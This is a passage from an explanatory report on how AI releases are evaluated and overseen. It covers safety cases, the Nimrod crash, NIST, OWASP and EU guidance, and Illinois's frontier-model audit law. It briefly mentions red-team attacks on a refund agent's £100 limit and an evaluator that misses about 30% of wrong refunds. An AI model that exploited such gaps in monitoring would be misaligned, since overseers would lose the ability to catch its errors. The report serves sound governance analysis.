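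| The agent rarely pays refunds the shop doesn't owe | It made no wrong refunds in 300 test conversations | The evaluator catches wrong refunds, and real requests resemble the tests | Partly. The evaluator misses about 30%, and only 100 customers took part in the pilot |
| No refund goes above £100 | Attacks on the limit failed | The payment code enforces the limit whatever the model writes | Yes, for this version |

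In the first row, the clean scan is evidence for the claim only if the scanner would have reported the flaw, and the shop's own test had already shown that it wouldn't. Writing down that condition exposes the gap in the argument. Someone who sees only the first two columns might miss it, because a clean scan sounds relevant to any claim about security.

OpenAI proposed using safety cases in September 2026. A month earlier, it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Safety cases suit a company that can't treat a low test score as proof that a model is safe.

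Critics worry that safety cases become paperwork, and this has happened with fatal results. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire risk. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as a form to complete.

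An AI company could easily repeat this. A team that has to finish its safety case by Friday will look for evidence that supports the claims, and a well-organised document may impress an executive more than a messy but honest list of doubts. As one remedy, the company could pay someone outside the team to spend a day attacking the argument, and attach their objections to the safety case even if the official rejects them.

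The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can hide a danger, but not how often good ones prevent harm. No one has yet tested whether they improve decisions about AI releases.

### What current standards cover

Official sources offer several definitions of an adequate test, all of them partial. NIST published AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared. The draft covers choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST states that automated benchmark evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

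In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a related best-practice guide with a narrower scope (NAAIMES, 2026). It does not cover the interpretation of results, red-team testing (even when automated), or evaluations of agents. The shop's behavioural scan is an automated red-team test of an agent, so the last two exclusions both apply to it, although NAAIMES notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

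OWASP, the foundation behind the AI Exchange, also runs an AI Testing Guide, which it still classes as an early-stage project. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide starts with threat modelling, followed by tests of the application, model, infrastructure and data. A team that followed this order would list wrong refunds as a threat before choosing a scanner, so it would be less likely to let the scanner's categories define the review.

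Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter may proceed with a model only after judging the model's systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

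| Text | Status | What it would add to the refund agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | The purpose of each automated test, and how the team ran and analysed it |
| OWASP's AI Testing Guide | Voluntary, version 1.0 | Threats listed before the tests, and tests in four areas |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Voluntary | Threats that nobody tested |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | A judgement that the risk is acceptable, and a date for looking again |
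| NIST's Risk Management Framework | Required for US government agencies | A named signatory, conditions and an expiry date |

The EU code doesn't apply to an organization that only uses a model, and the other four texts are optional for it, but it could still borrow from all five. A team that followed only AI 800-2 could produce a careful, reproducible test report without making anyone clearly responsible for deciding what to do with it. All five texts are guidance or rules, and none should count as evidence that the practices work.

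### Outside audits

An audit can check whether a company follows its own release process. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

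The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on compliance, internal controls and any material deviations. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy.

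The audit covers compliance with the Act, including whether the developer follows its published safety framework. It could catch a company that skipped a promised review before release, but it might miss one that held the review and applied a lenient threshold, because developers set their own thresholds. The Act also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement, but it doesn't explicitly require them to disclose what the assessments left untested.

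On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company agrees to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation, which the president called "self-policing".

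This structure separates duties much as the shop's does. One group builds the controls, others check them, and a committee oversees the result. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both report a successful audit after very different amounts of testing.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair. Illinois partly addresses it by requiring auditors to be competent and banning financial ties. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient.

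There is no evidence yet on whether such audits improve release decisions. The delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Once reports appear, researchers could compare the weaknesses auditors found with the incidents that followed.
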